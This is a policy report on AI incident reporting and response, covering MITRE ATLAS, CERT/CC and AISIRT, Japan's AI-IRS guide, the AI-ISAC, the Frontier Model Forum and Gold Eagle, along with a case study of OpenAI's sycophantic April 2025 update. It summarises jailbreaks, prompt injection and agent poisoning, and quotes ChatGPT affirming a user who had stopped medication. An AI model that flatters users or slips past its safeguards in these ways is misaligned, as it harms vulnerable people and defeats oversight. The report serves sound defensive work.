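MITRE cited two of its existing projects as models for the scheme. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which MITRE runs for CISA, gives publicly disclosed security flaws standard numbers. Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) is a database for finding and preventing aviation hazards. It collects data from routine flights and voluntary reports from airline staff, most of which involve no crash and no wrongdoing.

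CVE and ASIAS need very different kinds of information. One good description of a flaw is enough for a CVE number, and one well-documented attack can likewise justify a new technique in ATLAS. An analyst using ASIAS usually learns little from one pilot who came in to land too fast. If hundreds of flights do the same at one airport, the approach may be badly designed, but the analyst can only discover this by comparing them with records of ordinary flights.

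Suppose five health companies load new dosage tables in the same year, each with a decimal-point error. Four catch the error before retraining, and the fifth releases a dangerous chatbot. These errors don't belong in a threat catalogue, but an accident-sharing scheme would collect all five reports. The four near-misses might be the more valuable ones because they would show which checks had worked. With enough of them, the scheme's operators could advise every health company to adopt the check that had caught the most errors, such as having a pharmacist review its tables.

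Other bodies have worked out parts of what an accident report should contain. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, accepts a report if it describes a specific event, an actual or narrowly avoided harm, and an AI system without which the harm probably wouldn't have happened in the same way. The engineer's mistake meets all three criteria, and the archive's editors don't have to decide whether anyone attacked the system. For failures of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, *Defend AI together, or fail alone*, a commentary in SC Media, recommends recording what the agent saw and did, whether earlier testing had flagged the behaviour, whether anyone received a warning and which safeguards failed. A company could record nearly all of this for the faulty chatbot too.

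MITRE has the right experience to run such a scheme, because it already persuades competing airlines to share embarrassing data. MITRE would need to add questions about causes, explicitly ask for near-misses, and attract many more reports than a catalogue needs.

### Growth since 2024, and the missing count

The Secure AI programme for 2025 aimed to expand ATLAS, speed up incident sharing, produce vulnerability reports that others could reproduce, and help companies rehearse attacks. In *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense*, Sundar (2025) kept the broad wording of the launch, promising to share anonymised information about "attacks and failures".

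The catalogue has grown quickly. In September 2025 it had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies. Version 2026.05, last modified on 27 May 2026, has 16 tactics and 101 techniques (MITRE, 2026), and CyberDefenders counts 57 case studies in it. The totals may be higher by now, because MITRE has moved to monthly releases.

Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit this phase of Secure AI with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. They also report easier ways to propose additions to ATLAS and a first "rapid response" report, a quick analysis of a new AI security incident. They do not mention the AI Incident Sharing scheme, and MITRE does not appear to have published a count of the incidents it has received. That count can't be inferred from the number of case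 studies, which also draw on public reports and on exercises in which nobody was harmed.

Without a count of reports, it is hard to say whether companies use the scheme, since a trusted community might exchange reports without telling outsiders how many there are. But in August 2026 the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, said there was "no broadly adopted community framework for confidentially sharing AI operational failures", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. The foundation was promoting a new sharing proposal, so it had a reason to stress the gap. Still, the claim would be odd if MITRE's scheme had become the usual place to report accidents in its first two years.

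### Agents without an attacker

Many of the recent additions to ATLAS concern AI agents. Zenity, which sells security for agents, worked with MITRE on 14 new techniques and sub-techniques. In one of them, AI Agent Context Poisoning, an attacker manipulates the information an agent uses to decide what to do. Akamai's *What Is MITRE ATLAS and How Do Security Teams Use It?* describes two later additions. In AI Agent Clickbait, an attacker designs a web page or document to lure an agent into following instructions. In AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting, an attacker takes over an agent to reach the company systems it can log in to.

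In all three, a person either attacks the agent or uses it to carry out an attack. Cunningham and Dotter similarly write that agents act with less human oversight and so create "new opportunities for adversaries". The October release of ATT&CK, the parent catalogue, also added AI-related techniques and a campaign in which attackers used AI to help them break into Mexican government systems (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

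ATLAS therefore doesn't seem to treat an agent that acts without an attacker as a separate category. Responders could still use its terms. If an agent collected passwords that its operator didn't mean it to use, they could file this under Credential Access, the tactic for stealing account names and secrets, and search their logs as they would after a break-in. But ATLAS has no obvious place to record the task the operator had given the agent, the limits it was supposed to follow or the training that might explain why it ignored them. The operator would need this information before deciding whether it was safe to switch the agent back on.

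## Response teams for AI: Carnegie Mellon's AISIRT and Japan's incident guide

MITRE collects reports and passes them on, but it doesn't help anyone fix the problem. Carnegie Mellon University's AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) tries to help. The university's Software Engineering Institute, a research centre that the US government funds, set up the team in 2023 alongside the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), the first CSIRT, which the institute has run since 1988. In Japan, the AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) is instead a guide for organisations that want their own staff to be ready when an AI system fails, whether or not anyone attacked it.

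### A security team with AI specialists

AISIRT started work in August 2023 and was fully operational by October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. It is structured like an ordinary CSIRT, with an incident response group, tools for finding vulnerabilities, a framework for managing them and a service that follows wider developments. Machine-learning practitioners work alongside its network engineers and database administrators. It concentrates on AI systems used by defence and national security organisations. But in Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*, Greg Touhill, who directs the institute's CERT division, said it also takes reports from industry and consumers.

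After about six months, Touhill and his colleague Lauren McIlvenny listed "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities" as one of their lessons. Touhill argued that AI models run as software and that the reports reaching the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) looked much like those of the previous 30 years. Some of CERT/CC's published cases support him. In early 2025 it issued notes on PandasAI, a data analysis tool that a malicious prompt could trick into running an attacker's code, and on PyTorch Lightning, a toolkit for training models, which handled saved data unsafely. These flaws are in the programs, and the developers can correct them.

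Touhill also described two difficulties that are less common with ordinary software. AI systems are so large and complicated that it is extremely hard to tell an attack from a defect, and a model that keeps learning may never return to the state in which it failed. Some early reports turned out to be "self-inflicted wounds", caused by developers who skipped good engineering practice to get to market sooner. AISIRT has therefore had to investigate problems before knowing whether there was an attacker.

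The institute doesn't appear to have published a count of AISIRT's cases. Touhill said all the early reports were under embargo, and the public notes on AI flaws carry CERT/CC's name, so outsiders can't easily tell which AISIRT worked on.

### A jailbreak that affected rival companies

CERT/CC's main method is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately, CERT/CC contacts the companies whose products have it, and the public learns of it after those companies have had time to respond. This process can start before anyone has exploited the flaw.

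CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a chatbot ignores its safety rules. David Kuszmar reported one and Jacob Liddle reported the other. Nearly the same wording worked on competing products, which suggested that the products shared a weakness.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
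|---|---|
| 6 March | CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI |
| 18 March | CERT/CC notified Meta |
| 27 March | DeepSeek replied |
| 8 April | CERT/CC notified X |
| 25 April | CERT/CC published the note |
| 29 April | CERT/CC last revised it |

The first five companies had 50 days' warning and X had 17. Microsoft's Copilot is on the list of affected services, but the vendor section has no entry for Microsoft.

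DeepSeek questioned whether this was a vulnerability. The reporter's example seemed to reveal the model's internal settings, but DeepSeek said the model had hallucinated them. The company therefore considered it a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by that jailbreak but still listed its model among the affected services.

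It is unclear how the case ended. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had sent statements and changed their services, yet its vendor entries contain only DeepSeek's statement and list the other six companies' status as "Unknown". Those entries may be incomplete. An earlier note, CERT Coordination Center's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), quotes an OpenAI spokesperson but records elsewhere that OpenAI had sent no statement.

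That earlier case involved only one company and went more smoothly. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024, tested the jailbreak itself and published 45 days later, reporting that OpenAI had mitigated it. During the test, ChatGPT removed the tester's prompt for violating its usage policies but then answered it anyway, several times in a row. A coordinator who relied only on the reporter's or the company's account might have missed this.

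Both notes treat a safety guardrail as something an attacker can defeat, like a password check, even though the result is harmful text rather than stolen data. This is a fairly broad reading of "vulnerability". CISA sponsors the notes, although it left AI safety out of its own playbook. But the reading still requires someone to try to get past the guardrail, so it doesn't cover a patient who asks an ordinary question and is told to take a dangerous dose.

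### Where disclosure stops working

Most security notes include the version to install, but the jailbreak notes can't, because the companies run and update these models on their own servers. A hospital that had built a service on one of the models would have to trust that the company had fixed the problem or repeat the test itself.

Repeating the test may not settle the matter either. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on a new system for reporting AI flaws, notes that models lack "distinct exploited and non-exploited states", which makes them difficult to judge. Suppose a tester sends a forbidden request 20 times and gets an answer four times. After the company changes the model, another 20 attempts get one answer. The model is probably safer, but 20 attempts are too few to be sure, and nobody has agreed how low the rate must be before a coordinator can close the case. The paper also cites lessons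 that Householder and colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute drew in 2024 from coordinating such cases.

Even finding the affected companies can be hard. In 2020 CERT/CC published a note on a weakness in machine-learning classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, the usual method. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) points out that there was no easy way to notify the vendors because no list showed which products used which algorithms. Machine-learning researchers had known of the weakness for years, and a CVE number for it would probably have puzzled them.

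A flaw can also go without a CVE number when the vendor is obvious. In *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) describe a way to bypass the machine-learning model in Cylance's antivirus software that received a CERT/CC note but no CVE number. This matters because many companies check their systems against lists of CVE numbers. Cattell and colleagues propose the broader term "flaw" for bad model behaviour that the definition of a vulnerability leaves out, and a separate process for disclosing flaws.

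### Harmful behaviour with no security flaw

Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team* says AISIRT aims broadly to help ensure "safe and effective" AI, but describes its work as responding to threats and security incidents. The Software Engineering Institute also invited people to report AI attacks or vulnerabilities in AI systems. Those categories leave out safety problems caused by ordinary mistakes, such as an engineer misplacing a decimal point in a chatbot's dosage table.

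Since the summer of 2026, anyone has also been able to report an AI flaw, vulnerability or incident through Flaw Reporting for AI (FLARE-AI), an open-source website. Users fill in a form and choose who receives it, with options including developers, government agencies, incident databases and CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, staff from CERT/CC and AISIRT will review the reports they receive and arrange disclosure to the affected companies "if warranted".

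The university doesn't explain when disclosure is warranted, and there seems to be no public example of AISIRT accepting or rejecting a report of harm that involved no security flaw. It might well decline the decimal point error, which affects one company that already knows about it. If the faulty table came from a supplier that sold it to a dozen health companies, CERT/CC would be well placed to help. McIlvenny argues for sending reports to the institute because someone who spots a problem in one system usually isn't checking whether other vendors have it too. The same reasoning applies to a bad dosage table as much as to a jailbreak, although CERT/CC would have to be willing to coordinate a flaw that no attacker could use. Because the form can go to several places at once, the report could still reach an incident database if CERT/CC turned it down.

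### Japan's two criteria

The guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute avoids this problem by defining an AI incident as a case where a system unexpectedly departs from ethical norms or safety standards by more than society or the organisation will tolerate. The decimal point error qualifies whether or not the engineer had authority to edit the file. But "risk tolerance" is much vaguer than confidentiality or integrity, and a company that has never decided how many wrong answers it can accept will struggle to apply the definition during an incident.

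AI-IRS stands for AI Incident Response System, but it is a concept rather than a product. It leaves the existing security process in place and adds to it, partly because the institute expects many AI incidents to look like cybersecurity incidents at first. The institute starts from two problems. Responders often can't explain why an AI system did what it did, and they can't always stop the bad behaviour without shutting down everything else. It turns these into criteria for judging how ready an organisation is:

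- *Observability* is how well responders can follow, in real time, the system's internal state, the data moving through it and the basis for its decisions. If a chatbot looks up documents before it answers, for example, they would need a record of which documents it used.
- *Controllability* is how far they can limit the damage, ideally by stopping only the part that has gone wrong. They might cut off one bad document, or block an AI agent from one outside service.

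The institute ties observability to the detection and analysis phase of incident response, and controllability to containment, eradication and recovery. (It attributes these phases to Revision 3 of NIST's guidance, which had in fact replaced them.) Together the criteria give four possible situations:

| | Responders can control the system | Responders can't control it |
|---|---|---|
| **They can observe it** | Ideal: they find the fault and contain it quickly | Limited control: they see the fault but can't intervene |
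| **They can't observe it** | Limited observation: they can't find the cause, so they shut down too much | Unmanaged: they can do neither |

These incidents can happen without an attacker. In one of the institute's examples, a database that a chatbot searches accidentally contains personal information. If staff can't isolate the file containing it, they may have to take the whole service offline.

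### The mislabelled data, worked through

Two of the guide's three longer scenarios involve an attacker who plants hidden instructions in a document. The other describes an accident. Company D develops a base model, Company E trains it further on data from several sources, and Company F uses the resulting model to support its business decisions. Some of Company E's data is mislabeled, and the model gives bad instructions that damage Company F's relationship with a business partner.

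In the unmanaged version, Company D says that its base model is fine, and Company E has no detailed training logs to check. Nobody finds the cause. Company F suspends its use of AI, and its staff gradually lose interest in it.

In the ideal version, Company E has kept full records of its training and the origin of its data, and has linked them to Company F's system. When that system shows an anomaly, an "incident response AI" searches the retraining logs and finds the mislabelled data. Software then isolates the affected components and restores the model to a safe state before any human steps in.

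The record-keeping is the most convincing part of this. With similar records, the health chatbot company could trace a wrong dose to the new table and see who loaded it and when, which would also help tell the engineer's mistake from an intruder's tampering. Most of this is ordinary good practice that a company could start now.

The scenario is less convincing about detection. The institute doesn't explain what made the anomaly visible, and a wrong business instruction or a wrong dose can look just like a right one. The chatbot would read its table correctly and answer in its usual tone, and every log would look normal. To catch the error, a person or another system would have to know the correct dose. Observability in the institute's sense would probably help more after the first complaint than before it.

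The plan also relies on an AI that works out the cause of an incident and decides how much to shut down. The institute wants this because systems change too fast for manual improvements to keep up. But its argument starts from the difficulty of explaining what AI systems decide, and the incident response AI is presumably no easier to explain. The design would limit the danger by having the AI choose from containment measures that people had registered in advance, and by keeping logs good enough for an audit. A cautious company might still want a person to approve any action that can't easily be undone.

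### What each can show for itself

A company with a misbehaving model can contact AISIRT today. The Japanese guide doesn't come with a response team, so a company using it would have to handle the incident itself. But the guide is about having evidence ready, and an outside team may not be able to get that evidence unless the company has prepared it.

They could also help each other. The institute supports a proposal by the G7 countries' cybersecurity working group for an AI "software bill of materials", a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and other components in a system. If suppliers kept and shared such lists, CERT/CC would have a much better chance of finding every product with a given weakness.

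There is little evidence that either approach works. CERT/CC's notes show that it can take a report about a model, reproduce the behaviour in at least one case, contact seven competing developers in another, and publish within about two months. They don't show whether the fixes lasted. CERT/CC could check this with fairly little work by running the same prompts again six months later and publishing how often the prompts still worked.

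Japan's guide has even less evidence behind it, since its scenarios are hypothetical and the institute has left detailed procedures for later documents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for NIST's May workshop, lists the guide among existing resources, along with Carnegie Mellon's work on documenting incidents. This shows that people drafting US guidance know about the guide, but not that anyone has used it in a real incident.

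Outsiders can't easily judge how far other national CSIRTs have taken on AI incidents. A CSIRT without an AI team may still handle attacks on models, just as CERT/CC published its jailbreak notes through the same channel as its other work. A better test of how far a team's remit has changed is whether it would accept a case like the engineer's decimal point. Even Japan's guide doesn't tell companies to report such a case to the AI Safety Institute or to JPCERT/CC, the country's coordination centre for security incidents. The institute does call for an early warning network through which organisations would share AI vulnerabilities, signs of anomalies and countermeasures, because a company on its own may not notice that a fault has spread to others through a shared model.

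## The proposed information-sharing center for AI

The White House proposed an information sharing and analysis center for AI, the AI-ISAC, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with NIST's AI centre and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Its purpose, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, was "to promote the sharing of AI-security threat information and intelligence" across US critical infrastructure sectors. Japan's AI Safety Institute wants organisations to warn one another about faults that spread through a shared model, and the AI-ISAC is the nearest American equivalent.

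The AI-ISAC's remit would plainly cover an intruder who alters a chatbot's medical texts, but a malfunction is harder to fit in. Suppose a large AI developer updates its model, and the new version sometimes drops the decimal point when it reads a table. A health chatbot that runs on the model turns 2.5 milligrams into 25, and a bank's assistant quotes a loan rate of 65% instead of 6.5%. Nobody has attacked anything, but every company that uses the model needs to know the same day. Security staff wouldn't normally call this a threat, so on a strict reading it would fall outside the AI-ISAC's remit.

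The plan's passage on incident response, which the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) published with comments from its staff, is about limiting the damage to critical services "if systems fail". But the passage sets a separate task for NIST, and the AI-ISAC appears elsewhere in the plan. DHS could still give the new centre a broad charter, since existing ISACs deal with more than hacking.

### Where the plan stands

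The last public news of the AI-ISAC dates from 3 February 2026. Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity and now its acting director, told reporters that a "pre-decisional memo" with a couple of options was moving through government, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He didn't know of any timeline. He also said the government didn't want to duplicate what companies already had. Cybersecurity Dive reported his concern that a badly designed centre might lead the industry to create "a separate, parallel group" later. By February 2026, the leading developers had already been sharing information through their own group for almost a year.

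As of early December 2026, more than 16 months after the Action Plan, DHS does not appear to have announced a decision, a charter or a launch date. In July, the newest story on CyberScoop's AI-ISAC page was still its report on Andersen's February talk. Officials may still be working on the memo. They may also launch the center under another name, since the US government has started using "super intelligence" to mean AI. For now, developers have no center to join, and the one with the decimal-point fault would have to send its warning somewhere else.

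A private body has the same name as the proposed federal centre. The International Association of Certified ISAOs, whose members are information-sharing organisations, launched an AI-ISAC in October 2025 from offices at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. The launch notice, EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), advertises round-the-clock monitoring and response and a webinar with two former DHS officials. It does not claim that the government chose this body to carry out the Action Plan. More than three months later, Andersen still described the federal centre as undecided, so the two are evidently separate.

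The private AI-ISAC's stated mission includes the "safe, secure and trustworthy" use of AI, which is broad enough to cover malfunctions. A member could probably report a model that loses decimal points, for example. But the launch notice names no member companies, and a warning is only useful if the companies that run the faulty model receive it.

### Does AI need its own centre?

The information technology industry's existing ISAC, IT-ISAC, thinks the government should use the existing centres. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, it argues mainly that AI is one of many tools attackers use. There is no ISAC for phishing or customised malware, because members need one organisation that looks at all their threats together and tells them which to deal with first. A separate centre for each tool would make that harder.

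IT-ISAC also points out that the government can already share anything it knows about AI threats through channels that handle sensitive intelligence. IT-ISAC's members discuss AI in dedicated forums. Other ISACs also follow the subject, exchange information through their national council, and understand how a threat would affect their sector. IT-ISAC isn't neutral, because it would have to compete with a new centre for members and attention, but most of its points are sensible.

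The argument works best when attackers use AI against ordinary targets. A bank that receives a convincing fake e-mail needs to know who is sending such e-mails and how to block them, and it matters little whether a person or a model wrote them. The argument works less well for attacks on AI systems themselves, where the analyst may need to understand training data. IT-ISAC writes only about adversaries, so the argument doesn't address malfunctions such as the decimal-point fault, which no attacker caused.

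The case for a new centre is that the same model can be in use in every sector. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry, which Cybersecurity Dive took as a sign that the government sees AI security as a problem common to all sectors. In the case of the decimal-point fault, the hospital's security staff look to Health-ISAC and the bank's to FS-ISAC, while the developer, which knows most about the fault, may belong to neither. With a single AI centre, the developer would only have to write one warning.

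The national council already passes warnings between sectors, but someone must first recognise that a report is worth passing on. An analyst who works mainly on ransomware may not see why an AI system misreading a table in a hospital should concern a bank. A centre with AI specialists would be more likely to notice. DHS could also get much of the benefit by funding a group of these specialists inside IT-ISAC, which would be cheaper than creating a new organisation. Under either arrangement, DHS would still have to decide whether the specialists should accept reports of malfunctions.

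Shaun Ee, of the research group IAPS, welcomed the AI-ISAC and hoped that better information sharing early on would keep AI developers from repeating the mistake of ordinary software makers, who spent years putting features ahead of security. Morgan Peirce of CNAS welcomed the plan's incident response measures but thought they were too weak, because public-private partnerships in cybersecurity have concentrated on sharing information and neglected joint planning and training. She proposed that government and industry write response playbooks together and rehearse them regularly. This would also help with the decimal-point fault, because a hospital that hears about it within the hour still has to know who may switch the chatbot off.

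### Legal exposure and ANCHOR-CI

Companies also worry about the consequences of sharing bad news. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), a 2006 framework for meetings between government and industry, gave them some protection until DHS dismantled it in 2025. In mid-2026, CISA replaced it with the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI).

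*CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes four types of ANCHOR-CI council. Some represent a single sector, some deal with problems that several sectors share, and some are regional. The fourth type is for industries that don't fit the traditional sectors or that span several of them, which would suit AI developers well. The councils advise DHS and exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and good practice. Their authority lasts two years, and the DHS secretary can extend it.

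CIPAC gave participants liability protections so that executives could discuss incidents in a group without worrying about antitrust law or regulators. The DHS filing that set up ANCHOR-CI omits these protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said industry leaders had relied on the protections to talk candidly about vulnerabilities, and that the government must address the legal risks that keep companies from discussing sensitive incidents.

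The gap probably matters more for malfunctions than for attacks. A company that describes a break-in to an ANCHOR-CI council may still be able to rely on the 2015 sharing law, if what it shares counts as a threat indicator or a defensive measure. The developer with the decimal-point fault would have neither protection. If it told competitors and officials that its update had caused overdoses, a patient's lawyer might later question everyone present about it. And if three rival developers agreed at the same meeting to hold back their own updates until they had checked for the fault, their lawyers would ask whether this looked like collusion.

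A council could discuss the fault, since it covers risks as well as threats. But it is an advisory body, so the discussion would be more useful for planning how several sectors should prepare for future bad updates than for warning hospitals about this one.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The companies that build the most capable models didn't wait for an AI-ISAC. They share information through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that they support. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), named its six members in testimony to Congress as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share safety-relevant information about frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The agreement covers three categories, which Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026)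 sets out with examples:

| Category | The forum's examples | Would the decimal-point fault fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, data poisoning | Perhaps, as a weakness that affects the model's safety or "intended functionality" |
| Threats | Possible attackers, methods of attack, technical signs of an attack | No |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; model autonomy | No |

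The first category is the most promising one in any of these bodies, because a model that drops decimal points has a weakness that makes it less safe. However, all the forum's examples in this category are ways of attacking a model or getting around its safeguards. The forum also deliberately limits sharing to the most serious risks that are distinctive to frontier AI, because it wants each warning to reach the people who can act on it. It might therefore tell a member that reported dropped decimal points to file an ordinary bug report instead.

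An AI agent that exceeded its operator's limits would have a better chance, because model autonomy is on the forum's list of capabilities of concern and a member could describe what the agent did without having to find an attacker.

Members may use what they receive only for certain safety and security purposes, including testing models, planning for incidents and fixing weaknesses in their own systems. If the developer shared the decimal-point fault, Google or OpenAI could test its own models for it. The hospital and the bank aren't members, so the developer would have to warn them itself.

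The Frontier Model Forum reported good results after the first year in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It said members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts, which could serve either legitimate work or an attack. The forum gives no figures and no example of a malfunction. It plans to bring in other frontier developers and is exploring ways to share information with governments.

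The Frontier Model Forum keeps this work separate from formal incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority about an event that meets set criteria. In its slides for NIST's May workshop, the forum stated that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". It thinks voluntary sharing is better for near-misses and less serious events, and that very broad reporting rules would overwhelm regulators with minor cases. The health companies that caught a wrong dose before release would benefit from this approach if they had their own forum.

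It also warns against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a reporting duty. Suppose a law gives a developer three days to report a serious incident once it has reason to believe one has happened. On Monday an engineer tells the forum that a model may have got round its limits, and on Friday the company finishes its investigation and reports to the regulator. The regulator could count the three days from Monday's note, which would make the report late. Next time, the company's lawyers would tell the engineer to wait until the investigation was finished, and other developers would hear about the problem four days later.

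This is a reasonable concern, although the forum's members would have to report incidents themselves and would gain from a wide exemption. A narrow exemption would be enough. The law could stop regulators from using the note as evidence of when the company knew about the incident, while still requiring the company to report it. Otherwise, a company might tell its competitors about a dangerous failure without ever telling the government.

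### Gold Eagle and software flaws that AI finds

The government has moved much faster on Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026, and the White House launched it on 14 July. It brings together AI developers and operators of essential services, which is part of what the AI-ISAC was supposed to do. Reuters reported in *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* that the administration worried attackers would use new AI models to find weaknesses in the software of banks, hospitals and energy networks.

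Defenders can use the same models, but if 40 companies scan the same open-source program, its volunteer maintainers may receive 40 reports of one flaw, along with several reports of flaws that don't exist. A senior official told reporters that Gold Eagle would keep people from wasting effort on the same vulnerabilities and confirm that each one was real (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Engineers from industry and government would then decide which to fix first.

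CISA launched the software for this in August. It checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE, a platform from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute that CISA uses to contact vendors (ExecutiveGov, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*; Mondaq, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*).

Gold Eagle is described as handling flaws that AI finds in any software, such as a hospital's booking system. It is not a channel for AI incidents in general. A security hole in a toolkit for training models could go through Gold Eagle, because an attacker could exploit it. The decimal-point fault gives an attacker no way in, so it would most likely fail the first check. Attacks in progress don't belong there either, and Mondaq tells companies to keep reporting active incidents through the existing channels.

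### What would make a company warn others

Participation in these bodies is voluntary, and none of them appears to require members to warn others about a malfunction. Congress could make reporting mandatory. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, published by the law firm Baker Botts in November 2026, describes a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with members of Congress. The bill would require the largest developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Baker Botts calls it an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. The framework behind the bill covers only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending. The developer in the example might have to report, depending on what counts as "major", but a small health company that broke its own chatbot would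 not.

Without a duty to share, whether a company does so depends largely on what it gets in return. A developer benefits from sharing a jailbreak because its rivals will send it jailbreaks that probably work on its own models too. It gets less from sharing a malfunction. It already knows about the decimal points, and its rivals may not have the same fault and could use the news to win customers. The developer has a good commercial reason to warn its own customers, who would soon notice the wrong numbers anyway, but the information could also help other developers, one of which may be about to release a model trained in the same way.

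A reporting law alone wouldn't warn other developers, because the reports would go to the Commerce Department. Officials there would have to remove the trade secrets, write a warning that engineers could use, and send it to every company that might have the same fault. ISACs already do similar work with reports of attacks, so an AI-ISAC with a broad enough charter would be a sensible place for Commerce to send the reports.

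## A harm with no attacker: the ChatGPT sycophancy update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a faulty update much like the health chatbot's, but to ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week. The update made ChatGPT flatter people and agree with them far too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. The staff who trained and released the new version were authorised to do so, and nobody had broken in. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It published a short account of what went wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

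Some of the flattery was merely silly, such as praise for an obviously worthless business idea. Other answers could have hurt someone. One user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

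### What OpenAI changed

The update changed GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. After a model's basic training, OpenAI trains it further on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model answers a prompt, several "reward signals" score the answer, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct and another whether users like it. The weight engineers give each signal therefore affects how the finished model behaves.

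The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

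An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user asks whether to quit a steady job for a hopeless business. An honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If only the main signal counts, the honest answer scores higher, 8 to 6. If the thumbs signal gets 40% of the weight, the honest answer scores 6.4 and the flattering one 7.2, so training pushes the model towards flattery without the engineers having to decide to reward it.

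OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish the real weights. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, which suggests that the fault came at least partly from the combination. Such a fault would be harder to trace than a misplaced decimal point, because there may be no single bad entry.

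### What the tests missed

OpenAI put the new version through four kinds of check before release:

| Check | What it covers | Result in April |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | How the model feels to talk to | Some testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by a malicious user, but also answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No test tracked sycophancy |
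| Small A/B tests | Whether a sample of real users prefers the new version | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's own safety tests had some of the same bias as the security bodies, since the tests that could block a release were mostly about people with bad intentions. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

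The A/B tests had a different weakness, which was that they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and the new training had also used that feedback as a reward signal. A model trained to please people would probably do well on a test of whether it pleased them, so the good result was weak evidence that the update was safe. OpenAI could also learn little from it about the effects of weeks of flattery. The company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

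OpenAI had to weigh the expert testers' doubts against two sets of encouraging numbers, and it chose the numbers. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them precisely. It also promised to test for sycophancy and, in some cases, to let volunteers try models early.

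### How the problem came to light

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives, to reduce the flattery |
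| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours |

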